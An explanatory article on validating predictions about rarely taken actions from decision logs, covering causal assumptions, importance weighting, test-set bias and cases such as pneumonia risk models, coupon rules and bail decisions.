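# Validating predictions about rarely taken actions when past decisions depended on the state

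## What decision logs record and what they leave out

A decision log records past choices and what followed each one. A hospital's log holds each patient's findings on arrival, the treatment the doctors chose and whether the patient lived. An online shop's log holds what the shop knew about a visitor, the product it displayed and whether the visitor bought it. Organisations train predictive models on such logs and then want to use the models to act differently, for example by treating more patients at home or displaying other products. To do so, they need predictions about actions that earlier decision-makers rarely took in the same situations, and the log has the least data on those actions.

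Statisticians and epidemiologists treat this as a problem of causal inference, which means estimating what an action causes rather than what merely accompanies it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn to act from the rewards they receive, treat it as learning about one way of acting from data collected under another. The two approaches share much of their mathematics, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) translates between their vocabularies.

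### Rows, policies and hidden outcomes

Each row of a log has a state x (what the decision-maker knew about the case), an action a (what the decision-maker chose) and an outcome y (what followed). The logging policy, π0(a|x), is the probability that the decision-maker chose action a in state x. The decision-maker may be a program that draws actions at random with known probabilities, or the doctors on a ward, in which case π0(a|x) is the share of patients in state x for whom they chose a. The target policy, π(a|x), is a different way of choosing actions, whose results we want to predict. A predictive model f(x,a) takes a state and an action and returns a predicted outcome.

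For every case there is also an outcome that would have followed each action the decision-maker passed over. Statisticians call all of these potential outcomes and write Y(a) for the outcome under action a. An invented fragment of a hospital log looks like this:

| Patient | Action taken | Y(hospital) | Y(home) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 81 | hospital | died | ? |
| Aged 34 | home | ? | lived |
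| Aged 67, asthma | hospital | lived | ? |

Each row of a decision log lacks the outcome that would have followed if the decision had been different, and a longer log only adds more rows with the same gap. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same case, so the effect of the action on that case can't be observed either.

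Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and then off learns what the switch does, provided the bulb was not flickering on its own. The other is to estimate averages rather than the effect in a single case, using the cases that received each action to estimate the average outcome under that action. Both depend on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

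Most work on decision logs takes a statistical approach and estimates E[Y(a) | x], the average outcome if every case in state x received action a. Rawat distinguishes this kind of counterfactual prediction from the harder question of what would have happened to one particular patient under a different choice, given everything that did happen to that patient. Answering that question requires a full causal model of the process.

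### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a research project centred on the University of Pittsburgh set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main database. It covered 14,199 adults discharged from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988, with 46 findings for each, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

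*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 probability of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program in the project, which learned readable if-then rules, had produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

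Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care lowered their death rate. A model that learned this pattern would give these patients a low risk score, and a hospital that used the score to decide admissions would send them home without the care that had produced the low score.

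A later account of the episode, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains the cause more tentatively. In it, the doctors thought that hospitals "probably" admitted most such patients at once and "possibly" sent them to intensive care, and that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. Arriving early might also protect a patient who is then treated at home, but intensive care cannot. The 46 findings do not include the level of care, so the models could not separate the effect of intensive care from that of arriving early.

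The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by dropping the asthma variable or retraining without patients who had asthma, but they worried about other patterns they had not found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them see and change the weight on asthma.

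Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 patients. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it. The original researchers had not noticed these two effects, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have a similar explanation to the asthma effect.

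It would be a mistake to say that these models were simply wrong. They took no action as input, so they predicted y from x alone, and what such a model learns is an average over the logging policy's choices:

f(x) ≈ Σa π0(a|x) E[Y | x, a]

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care". For an asthma patient whom doctors will go on treating as before, the low number is right. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accordingly calls the model a good one for health insurers, and one that needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The problem has not gone away either. van Geloven and colleagues point to QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the follow-up period, so a person may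 appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

The pneumonia database had a more basic gap because it included only hospital inpatients. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) acknowledged that a model trained on such data could learn only the risk of dying as an inpatient. To use that risk to decide who could be treated at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients such as those with asthma. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption directly, but the researchers judged such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would have been treated at home.

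Better data helped only partly. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. On 686 test patients, its best model marked 394 as suitable for home treatment, and five of those (1.3%) had died or suffered severe complications or emergencies. Doctors had treated only 280 of the 686 at home, so at least 114 of the 394 were treated in hospital, and nobody observed how those patients would have fared at home. The paper assumes that their outcomes would have been the same, and its estimate of roughly $1.5 billion in savings depends on this assumption. It argues that the assumption is more plausible for patients at very low risk. This argument is reasonable for a healthy 30-year-old but weak for anybody whose risk is low because of hospital treatment.

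### Two questions to put to a log

The pneumonia researchers needed answers to two questions that are easy to run together. One is whether f is accurate for a given action: how close is f(x, home) to E[Y(home) | x], for the patients whom someone might send home? The other is what value a target policy would have, where value means the average outcome if that policy made all the choices:

V(π) = E[ Σa π(a|x) E[Y(a) | x] ]

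with the outer average taken over the states that occur.

A model f can give a good estimate of a policy's value, V(π), and still predict badly for individual patients. Suppose f overstates the risk of home treatment for young patients and understates it for old ones by the same amount. The errors can cancel in the value of a policy that sends everyone home, while the advice for each patient is bad. If the target policy never takes an action, f's errors on that action don't affect the value estimate at all. Reweighting the logged outcomes can even give an estimate of V(π) without any predictive model. Ordinary test error, a model's average error on held-out records, is not enough to judge either the individual predictions or the value estimate, because the logging policy chose the actions in those records too.

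### When a log can answer them

An analyst can answer both questions from a log if three conditions hold. UC Davis' *Observational Studies* lists them as exchangeability, positivity and consistency, though their names vary in the literature.

Consistency means that when a case received action a, the outcome in the log is Y(a). This requires the action's label to refer to one specific action. If "hospital" covers both intensive care and an ordinary ward, consistency fails, because an asthma patient's survival in intensive care can't be used to predict what would happen on a ward.

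No unrecorded confounder (exchangeability) means that, among cases with the same x, the action taken was independent of the potential outcomes. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a heart-disease model from New Zealand for which this assumption fails. For one example patient, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11% on blood-pressure medication and 8% off it, most likely because past hypertension, which the model omits, led both to the prescription and to the higher risk.

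Coverage (positivity, or overlap) means that π0(a|x) is above zero wherever the target policy might choose a. It fails for home treatment in the 1987–88 pneumonia data, which contain no patients treated at home. The University of Oxford's *Causal assumptions* also gives a stricter version, in which the probability must stay above some fixed ε > 0. The stricter version is often the one that matters in practice, because an action with a probability of one in a million satisfies the weaker condition but will be missing from almost any real log.

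Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, show where each condition does its work. Write A for the action that a case actually received. Then:

E[Y(a) | x] = E[Y(a) | x, A = a] = E[Y | x, A = a]

The first step replaces all cases in state x with those that received a, which is valid if there is no unrecorded confounder. Coverage guarantees that such cases exist. The second step uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the recorded one. Together, the steps express a counterfactual quantity as an average that an analyst can compute from the log.

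In the asthma case, the log recorded asthma in x, but it had no cases of home treatment and did not distinguish between levels of hospital care. More records of the same kind would not have supplied either kind of information.

### Propensities and importance weights

The propensity of a logged action, π0(a|x), is the probability that the logging policy gave to that action in that state. Analysts use it mainly to correct for the log containing too many cases of some actions and too few of others. Hernán and Robins describe an invented trial of heart transplants with 20 patients. The investigators assign a transplant with probability 0.5 to patients in non-critical condition and 0.75 to those in critical condition. Transplants look harmful in the raw figures, where 7 of the 13 patients who received one died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not receive one.

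To find what would have happened had nobody received a transplant, each patient without one has to stand in for similar patients who had one. The importance weight does this. It is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity:

w = π(a|x) / π0(a|x)

| Condition | Logged action | Patients | Deaths | Propensity | Weight under "no transplants" | Weighted deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
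| Non-critical | transplant | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-critical | none | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical | transplant | 9 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical | none | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |

The weighted deaths come to 10 out of 20, a risk of 50%. The same sum for a policy of giving everyone a transplant, with weights of 2 and 1.33, also gives 10. The transplant has no effect on average. It appeared harmful because patients who were already sicker received more transplants.

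The method works because action a occurs in state x with probability π0(a|x), and multiplying by π(a|x)/π0(a|x) gives π(a|x), its frequency under the target policy. Averaging w·y over all rows therefore estimates V(π). Another method is to calculate the death rate for each condition and action, then average the rates over the two conditions. Hernán and Robins prove that both methods give the same answer whenever coverage holds.

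Weighted estimates are less reliable for rare actions because a few logged cases can dominate them. If the logging policy chose an action once in a hundred cases and the target policy would always choose it, each logged instance gets a weight of 100, so one patient's death counts as a hundred. If the propensity is zero, the log contains no instances of the action to weight.

### Sequences of decisions

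Many decisions come in series, as when a doctor adjusts a dose every day and today's dose affects tomorrow's state. The record of one series, x1, a1, r1, x2, a2, r2 and so on, is called a trajectory, where the reward r is a number that scores what followed each action. The value of a policy is the average total reward over the trajectories it would produce, often with later rewards discounted. Reinforcement-learning researchers write Vπ(x) for the value of following policy π from state x onward, and Qπ(x,a) for the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards. They call the estimation "off-policy" when the data come from a policy other than π. Rawat stresses that this label describes only where the data came from. A causal interpretation of the estimate still requires consistency and, at every step, no unrecorded confounders given the history so far. Coverage is harder to achieve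 than in the one-step case because a new policy can lead to states that the old one never reached. For example, if doctors never went above a low dose, their log has no patient in the second week of a high one.

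## Why an ordinary test set misjudges rare actions

Ordinary test error is a fair estimate of a model's future performance if decision-makers keep choosing actions as they did before. Splitting the error by state and action shows how misleading that estimate can be if they change policy.

### One set of errors, two averages

Let p(x) be the share of cases in state x, and let e(x,a) be the model's average squared error if cases in state x received action a:

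e(x,a) = E[ (Y(a) − f(x,a))² | x ]

If there is no unrecorded confounder, the held-out rows with state x and action a give a fair estimate of e(x,a). Those rows make up a share p(x)π0(a|x) of the test set, so

ordinary test error = Σx Σa p(x) π0(a|x) e(x,a)

Under the target policy, the same errors would occur in different proportions:

target error = Σx Σa p(x) π(a|x) e(x,a)

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, concentrate on the special case in which everyone receives the same action. In general, the gap between the two errors is

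Σx Σa p(x) [π(a|x) − π0(a|x)] e(x,a)

The gap disappears if the two policies are the same or if the model is equally accurate for every action within each state. The second condition rarely holds, because a model trained on the same log has the fewest examples of the actions the logging policy avoided.

### A clinic with two kinds of patient

In an invented clinic, 80% of patients have a mild illness and 20% a severe one. The doctors treat 5% of the mild patients and 95% of the severe ones. A month later, they give each patient a health score between 0 and 1. A model predicts this score from how severe the patient's illness was and whether they were treated. Its squared error averages 0.01 (a typical miss of 0.1) in every group except untreated severe patients, where it averages 0.25 (a typical miss of 0.5).

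| Patients | Squared error | Share of the log | Share of untreated rows | Share if the clinic treated nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild, treated | 0.01 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, untreated | 0.01 | 76% | 98.7% | 80% |
| Severe, treated | 0.01 | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Severe, untreated | 0.25 | 1% | 1.3% | 20% |
| **Average error** | | **0.0124** | **0.0131** | **0.058** |

The ordinary test error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0124. If the clinic treated nobody, the error would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058, nearly five times as large.

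The clinic leaves 77% of its patients untreated, so counting actions alone would not reveal a problem. But it rarely leaves severe patients untreated, and the model predicts poorly for those patients. For a policy of treating everyone, by contrast, the model's error is 0.01, slightly lower than its error on the ordinary test set. The correction to a test score therefore depends on the policy being evaluated.

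Ordinary test error can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second model has an error of 0.01 for severe untreated patients and 0.0125 for everyone else. Its ordinary test error is 0.0125, slightly higher than the first model's. If the clinic treated nobody, its error would be 0.012, compared with 0.058 for the first model.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows a reversal of this kind with film ratings. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so low ratings are scarce in the data. To imitate this, the researchers took a partly synthetic table of ratings in which they knew every entry and revealed about 5% of it, favouring high ratings. They then compared two sets of predictions. One gave five stars to a number of films that deserved one, but was otherwise perfect. The other made the same number of mistakes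 on films that deserved four. The first set had the larger true average error, at 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the revealed ratings, its error appeared much smaller, at 0.011 against 0.173, because the one-star films it got wrong were rarely revealed.

### Keeping only the rows with the right action

Dropping treated patients from the test set fixes one problem for an analyst who wants to know about untreated patients. The problem arises when a model predicts the outcome of a single action and the analyst scores it on rows with other actions. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, the aim was to predict outcomes without treatment, but about half of the simulated patients received a treatment that lowered the outcome by 3 points. A model fitted to all patients regardless of treatment had a test error of 2.9, and a model fitted to predict untreated outcomes had a test error of 5.5. With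 treatment withheld from everyone, the errors were 3.6 and 1.0. The second model had the higher error on the original test set because its predictions excluded the effect of treatment, as intended, while the test set included treated patients.

In the clinic, however, keeping only the untreated rows raises the error estimate from 0.0124 to just 0.0131. Severe patients are 20% of the clinic's patients and 1.3% of its untreated rows, because the doctors rarely left a severe patient untreated. Selecting the rows with action a gives each state the weight

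p(x | a) = p(x) π0(a|x) / Σx′ p(x′) π0(a|x′)

whereas a policy of always choosing a needs the weight p(x). If the logging policy chose a with the same probability c in every state, c would cancel and the two weights would match. Had the clinic tossed a weighted coin to decide whom to treat, 20% of its untreated patients would have been severe, on average, and their rows would have given the correct error of 0.058.

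This would be true even if the coin left only one patient in a hundred untreated. The error over the whole log would then be about 0.0105, but the untreated rows alone would still give 0.058 on average. Rarity by itself makes that estimate noisy and hides the errors in the overall average. The selected rows become unrepresentative because the action depends on the state. They are still representative within one state, so the severe untreated rows correctly give 0.25, and an analyst can recover 0.058 by reweighting the untreated rows so that severe patients carry 20% of the weight.

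Real data have produced the same kind of disagreement. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, studied over 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the researchers wanted to predict whether a family would be the subject of another call within six months if nobody investigated. They compared a model trained on all the calls with one trained only on calls that staff had not investigated. The first model looked better when tested on all calls, but the two looked equally good when tested only on uninvestigated calls. When the researchers estimated performance for the whole population of calls, adjusting for how staff had chosen which ones to investigate, the second model performed better.

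That last result depends on assumptions, because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. Coston and colleagues therefore also checked the models against children whom social workers later removed from their homes, presumably among the most serious cases. If staff investigated the half of calls ranked riskiest, they would reach just over half of these children using the first model and 73% using the second. This check assumes that social workers judge risk well, but it supports the population-wide estimate over either simple test.

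Selecting rows can also make a good model look bad. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, simulated patients who could start treatment at any of several visits, and tested a correctly specified model of their risk without treatment. The model was well calibrated (predicted risks matched actual frequencies) and more informative than assigning everyone the average risk. But when it was tested only on patients who never started treatment, its predicted risks seemed wrong, and on one overall measure it did no better than assigning the average.

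### More rows of the same kind

A larger test set reduces random error, which isn't the main problem here. Suppose for simplicity that every patient in a group has the group's average error. With 1,000 rows, the 95% margin around the ordinary test error of 0.0124 is about 0.0015. With 100,000 rows, it is about 0.00015. The larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the error under past decisions, but the error under a policy of treating nobody is still 0.058.

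Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for such errors. For any part of a population, however selected,

average in the sample − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is how much the quantity varies across the population (its standard deviation), and ρ is the correlation between the quantity and being in the sample. In the clinic, the quantity is the error that the model would make on each patient without treatment, and the sample is the 77% whom the doctors left untreated. Then ρ is about −0.855, the middle term about 0.547 and σ is 0.096. Their product is −0.045, exactly the gap between 0.0131 and 0.058 after rounding. None of the three terms changes if the clinic records ten times as many patients and goes on treating them in the same way.

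Even a tiny ρ can make estimates much less accurate when the population is large. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it to a survey. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week that overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 was off by 14.

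Extra rows still help an analyst who looks at the right group. With a hundred times as many rows, the clinic would have about 1,000 severe untreated patients instead of about 10, enough to measure the model's error on them precisely.

### How this differs from ordinary covariate shift

Under covariate shift, inputs occur in different proportions in the population where a model is used than in its data, but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that when the model has the wrong form, the best weight for each observation in a large sample is the ratio of how common its input is in the population to how common it is in the data. A model with the right form can learn the relation without such weights. But standard cross-validation, which tests a model on each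 part of the data in turn, becomes biased under covariate shift, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply this idea to decision logs by treating the state and the action together as the input. The ratio of frequencies is then

p(x)π(a|x) / p(x)π0(a|x) = π(a|x) / π0(a|x)

which is the importance weight. The states keep their frequencies and p(x) cancels. This is a real simplification, because a state may contain hundreds of measurements while there may be only a few actions to choose from. If a program drew the actions and recorded their probabilities, the analyst knows the ratio exactly.

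Other features of decision logs make the problem harder. An analyst with a decision log knows which state-action pairs the new policy would produce but cannot observe their outcomes, whereas a hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere can test it on outcomes from its own patients. The analyst also cannot safely assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, since an unrecorded confounder would change it. When decisions are made in sequence, the state distribution p(x) changes too.

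### Few records, no records and misleading records

When a log has too few records of a rare action, more data is needed. One in every hundred rows of the clinic's log is a severe untreated patient, so collecting 100 of them takes about 10,000 patients. If the clinic considered it ethical for doctors to randomly leave 10% of severe patients untreated, instead of the present 5%, about 5,000 patients would be enough.

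If the doctors treated every severe patient, no amount of further logging would help. The ordinary test error would fall to 0.01, because the group on which the model does badly would no longer be in the test set. Any prediction for severe untreated patients would then be what *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) calls "pure extrapolation", based on the model's assumptions rather than on data. The clinic would have to find data elsewhere, run an experiment, accept a range of possible answers, or restrict itself to policies that treat severe patients.

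Records can also mislead because the decision-maker acted on something the log leaves out. Suppose the clinic's doctors leave a severe patient untreated only when the patient looks unusually robust, and do not record this. Such patients score about 0.8 without treatment, but severe patients in general would score about 0.3. A model that predicts 0.8 without treatment for every severe patient could have an error of 0.01 on the logged rows but about 0.26 across all severe patients. Every group in the test set would show an error of 0.01, and so would any reweighted average of the groups. *GeoACE* (Haghpanah Jahromi, Taheri and Azimifar, 2026) acknowledges that neither balancing the groups nor weighting an ensemble of models can fix this problem or supply an action missing from the data.

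*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes a case where this problem cannot arise. The logging policy chooses actions using only information that the model also receives, and any randomness in its choices is unrelated to hidden influences on the outcome. A program that chooses actions from recorded inputs can be designed to meet this condition. When doctors choose the actions, an analyst has to find out what they noticed about their patients and whether it was logged.

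## Finding out how the logged actions were chosen

Before fitting anything to a log, an analyst should find out who or what chose the actions and what information went into each choice. A program that drew actions at random and a doctor who chose them after an unrecorded conversation can leave tables that look identical. The program's table can give an unbiased estimate of a new policy's value, but the doctor's may not. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews four decades of attempts to estimate effects without experiments and recommends the same starting point.

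| Logger | What its log permits | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program that draws actions at random and records the propensities | Weighting with exact propensities | Whether actions occur as often as the recorded propensities imply |
| A program or person whose choices vary at random given the recorded state, with unknown propensities | Weighting with estimated propensities | Calibration, overall and within groups of similar cases |
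| A fixed rule | Estimates for cases near the rule's threshold | Whether rerunning the rule reproduces the logged actions |
| A program that adapts to earlier outcomes | Weighting with the propensity at the time of each decision | Whether each row identifies the version of the program that made the choice |
| A person who saw more than the log contains | A range of answers, unless there is some outside source of random variation | What the person knew, and how much it could have mattered |

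Many logs contain actions chosen in different ways. A shop might choose actions at random for 1% of its visitors and apply a fixed rule to the rest, so it is better to classify each row than the whole log.

### Random draws, with and without recorded propensities

If a program draws each action at random, using only the recorded state, there can be no unrecorded confounder. The saved propensities might still be wrong, but two counts can test them. Among rows where the program gave an action a propensity of about 10%, it should have taken that action about 10% of the time. And for any action a that always has some chance of occurring,

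(1/n) Σi 1{ai = a} / π0(a|xi) ≈ 1

where the sum runs over all n rows, and 1{ai = a} is 1 if row i has action a and 0 otherwise.

If the counts differ from what was expected, some later step may have changed the action. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes how this can happen on Facebook. The site fills several advertising slots at once, and a user may never scroll down to the slot an advertiser won. A log of the ads that won slots therefore differs from a log of the ads that people saw. An analyst who knows only the probability of winning a slot can evaluate the decision to place an ad, but not the effect of seeing it.

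Often nobody saved the propensities, so the analyst has to fit a model that predicts the action from the state. This is an ordinary prediction problem, because every row records which action the logger took. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model of human decisions can be tested in the standard way even when a model of the outcomes can't.

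Calibration is the most important test here. The analyst sorts held-out rows by estimated propensity and checks that actions with an estimate of about 5% occur about 5% of the time. Small propensities need the most care. If the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, the importance weight falls from 100 to 50, but the error barely affects the model's overall accuracy. High accuracy isn't the goal either, because if a model could predict every action perfectly from the state, each state would have only one action and there would be nothing to compare.

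Calibration needs checking within groups of similar states, because a model can be calibrated over the whole log and still give the wrong propensities within those groups. In the invented transplant trial described earlier, 13 of the 20 patients received a transplant, so a model that gave every patient a propensity of 0.65 would be perfectly calibrated overall. But its weights would treat all patients with the same action alike, and so would reproduce the misleading raw death rates of 54% with a transplant and 43% without. Splitting the patients by condition reveals the error, because 50% of the non-critical patients and 75% of the critical ones received transplants. It also helps to check balance, which means that after weighting, the patients with each action should resemble the whole population on every recorded variable.

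No check of this kind can detect an influence that is missing from the log. A propensity model may be perfectly calibrated on everything in x even if the doctors also acted on something that x does not include.

### Fixed rules and the cases near the threshold

Companies often use rules with no randomness, such as "offer a coupon if the predicted benefit exceeds c". Every propensity is then 0 or 1, and weighting fails wherever the target policy differs from the rule. But a customer just above the threshold, who received a coupon, may be almost the same as a customer just below it, who didn't. Economists have long compared such cases, using a method called regression discontinuity.

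*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to rules with many inputs and several actions. The method requires a runnable copy of the rule. For each logged case, the analyst makes many slightly altered versions of the state, runs the rule on each and records how often each action results. These frequencies are the case's approximate propensities. They are still 0 or 1 for cases far from any threshold, but lie between 0 and 1 for cases near a threshold.

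The analyst then keeps only the cases near a threshold and regresses their outcomes on the action and its approximate propensity. With two actions, the regression gives a single number β for the effect of taking the action. The value of another policy follows from

V(π) = V(π0) + β × (change in the share of cases that receive the action)

The regression is reliable near the threshold if average outcomes change smoothly there. Applying β to everyone else requires the much stronger assumption that the action has the same average effect in every state.

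Narita and colleagues applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace. Four days after signing up, customers who had not yet bought anything could receive a coupon for points worth about $8. A model with more than 200 inputs predicted how much a coupon would increase each customer's purchases, and the company's rule selected the top 80%. Of the 89,486 customers in the data, between 2,758 and 9,602 counted as near the threshold, depending on how widely the researchers altered the inputs.

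Over the next 18 days, customers selected for coupons spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the threshold, however, selection raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average. The simple comparison was misleading because the rule tended to select customers who were unlikely to buy anything without a coupon. Mercari keeps 10% of each purchase, so a wider campaign would pay for itself if each extra dollar of points brought in more than $10 of purchases. The estimates ranged from $80 to $134.

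These estimates are imprecise. The narrowest definition of "near" gave $80, with a standard error of $130. The widest gave $92, with a standard error of $28, which is clearly above $10 but relies on less similar customers. Assuming a constant effect is also odd, because Mercari ranked its customers by how much it expected a coupon to affect them. Narita and colleagues acknowledge that, without this assumption, the result supports lowering the threshold only slightly. Their simulations don't resolve this, because the researchers gave each action the same average effect in every state.

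An analyst with such a log should rerun the rule on every row. Where the result differs from the logged action, staff may have overridden the rule, or someone may have changed it without documenting the change. If cases cluster just on the favourable side of the threshold, people may have adjusted their answers to qualify.

### Programs that adapt to earlier outcomes

Some programs take an action more often after it has done well, which biases simple averages from their logs. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and a program tries it a second time only if the first attempt succeeds. Half of such logs have a success rate of 0%, a quarter have 50% and a quarter have 100%. The average is 37.5% because the program stops collecting data after an initial failure.

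Weights can correct this if the action always has a nonzero probability. If the program made the second attempt with a probability of 10% after a failure and recorded that probability, each of those rare second attempts would count ten times, and the weighted estimate would be right on average. The recorded probability, or propensity, has to be the one that applied at that moment, given all the data the program had received by then. The log should therefore identify the version of the program behind each row or save the propensity itself. Rows in such a log also depend on one another, so ordinary formulas for standard errors may fail.

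Changes in a rule can be useful. Narita and colleagues describe an earlier approach that treats a series of different rules as a single mixed policy. If a shop offered coupons to one kind of customer in March and another kind in April, the combined log includes offers to both kinds. This works if the customers and their behaviour didn't change between the two months for other reasons.

### People who saw more than they recorded

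When people choose the actions, they usually know things that the log leaves out. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a physician who looks at a new electrocardiogram and a social worker who hears the details of a case over the phone. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes caseworkers who decide which homeless people receive housing. The caseworkers see a standard survey, but a client may also mention domestic violence in conversation, and nobody enters it in the data.

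Bail decisions are a hard case of this problem. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts want to predict who would fail to appear or commit another crime if released, but they can observe this only for defendants whom judges released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that name. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that a model trained on such data estimates the risk of people whom a judge considered safe enough to release, which may be lower than the risk of everyone with the same record. If judges jail young defendants who seem agitated in court and release the calm ones, the data will make young defendants look safer than they are.

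Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences in leniency between judges. In an invented example, a court assigns cases to judges at random. One judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 70, of whom five fail to appear. An algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and jails the 20 with the highest predicted risk. The data include the outcomes of all the remaining 70. If only three of them failed to appear, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

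In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this kind of comparison alongside a broader simulation with data from New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The simulation released some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people whom judges had released.

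There are several objections to relying on differences in leniency:

- Courts may not assign cases at random. A judge who handles minor offences will release more people for that reason alone.
- The algorithm starts from the lenient judge's choices, so it benefits from whatever that judge noticed in court. The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using such information.
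- The method can show what would happen if a lenient judge jailed more people. It provides no outcomes for defendants whom every judge jails. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.
- "Release" is not a single action. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, list release without conditions, release under supervision and money bail as separate options, and a defendant's behaviour may depend on which one the judge chose.
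- Judges may care about harms that the algorithm doesn't predict. An algorithm that is better at predicting missed court dates might be worse at protecting a victim.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement between expert decision-makers where outcomes are missing. If a model of past decisions gives a case less than a 5% chance of having an observed outcome, they assume the experts were right and add the case to the training data with the experts' prediction as its outcome. This also copies any mistake that the experts all share into the training data.

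More recently, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) have studied what an analyst can establish without assuming that the experts were right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* covers the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by whether both groups receive a decision equally often. They derive a test for existing algorithms that makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. If an algorithm fails the test, they can construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. If recorded attributes fully explain which outcomes are missing, weighting gives a precise estimate of the whole trade-off. The work is theoretical so far, and they are still preparing software and applications.

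### How much a hidden influence could change the answer

An analyst who can't rule out an unrecorded confounder can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. A common way to express its strength is a number Γ (gamma), which limits how far the true odds of an action can differ from the odds estimated from the log. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, write the limit as

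1/Γ ≤ [p/(1−p)] / [p̂/(1−p̂)] ≤ Γ

where p̂ is the estimated propensity and p is the probability given everything the decision-maker knew. If Γ is 1, there is no unrecorded confounder and the estimates are exact. If Γ is 2, something missing from the log could have doubled or halved the odds for any patient.
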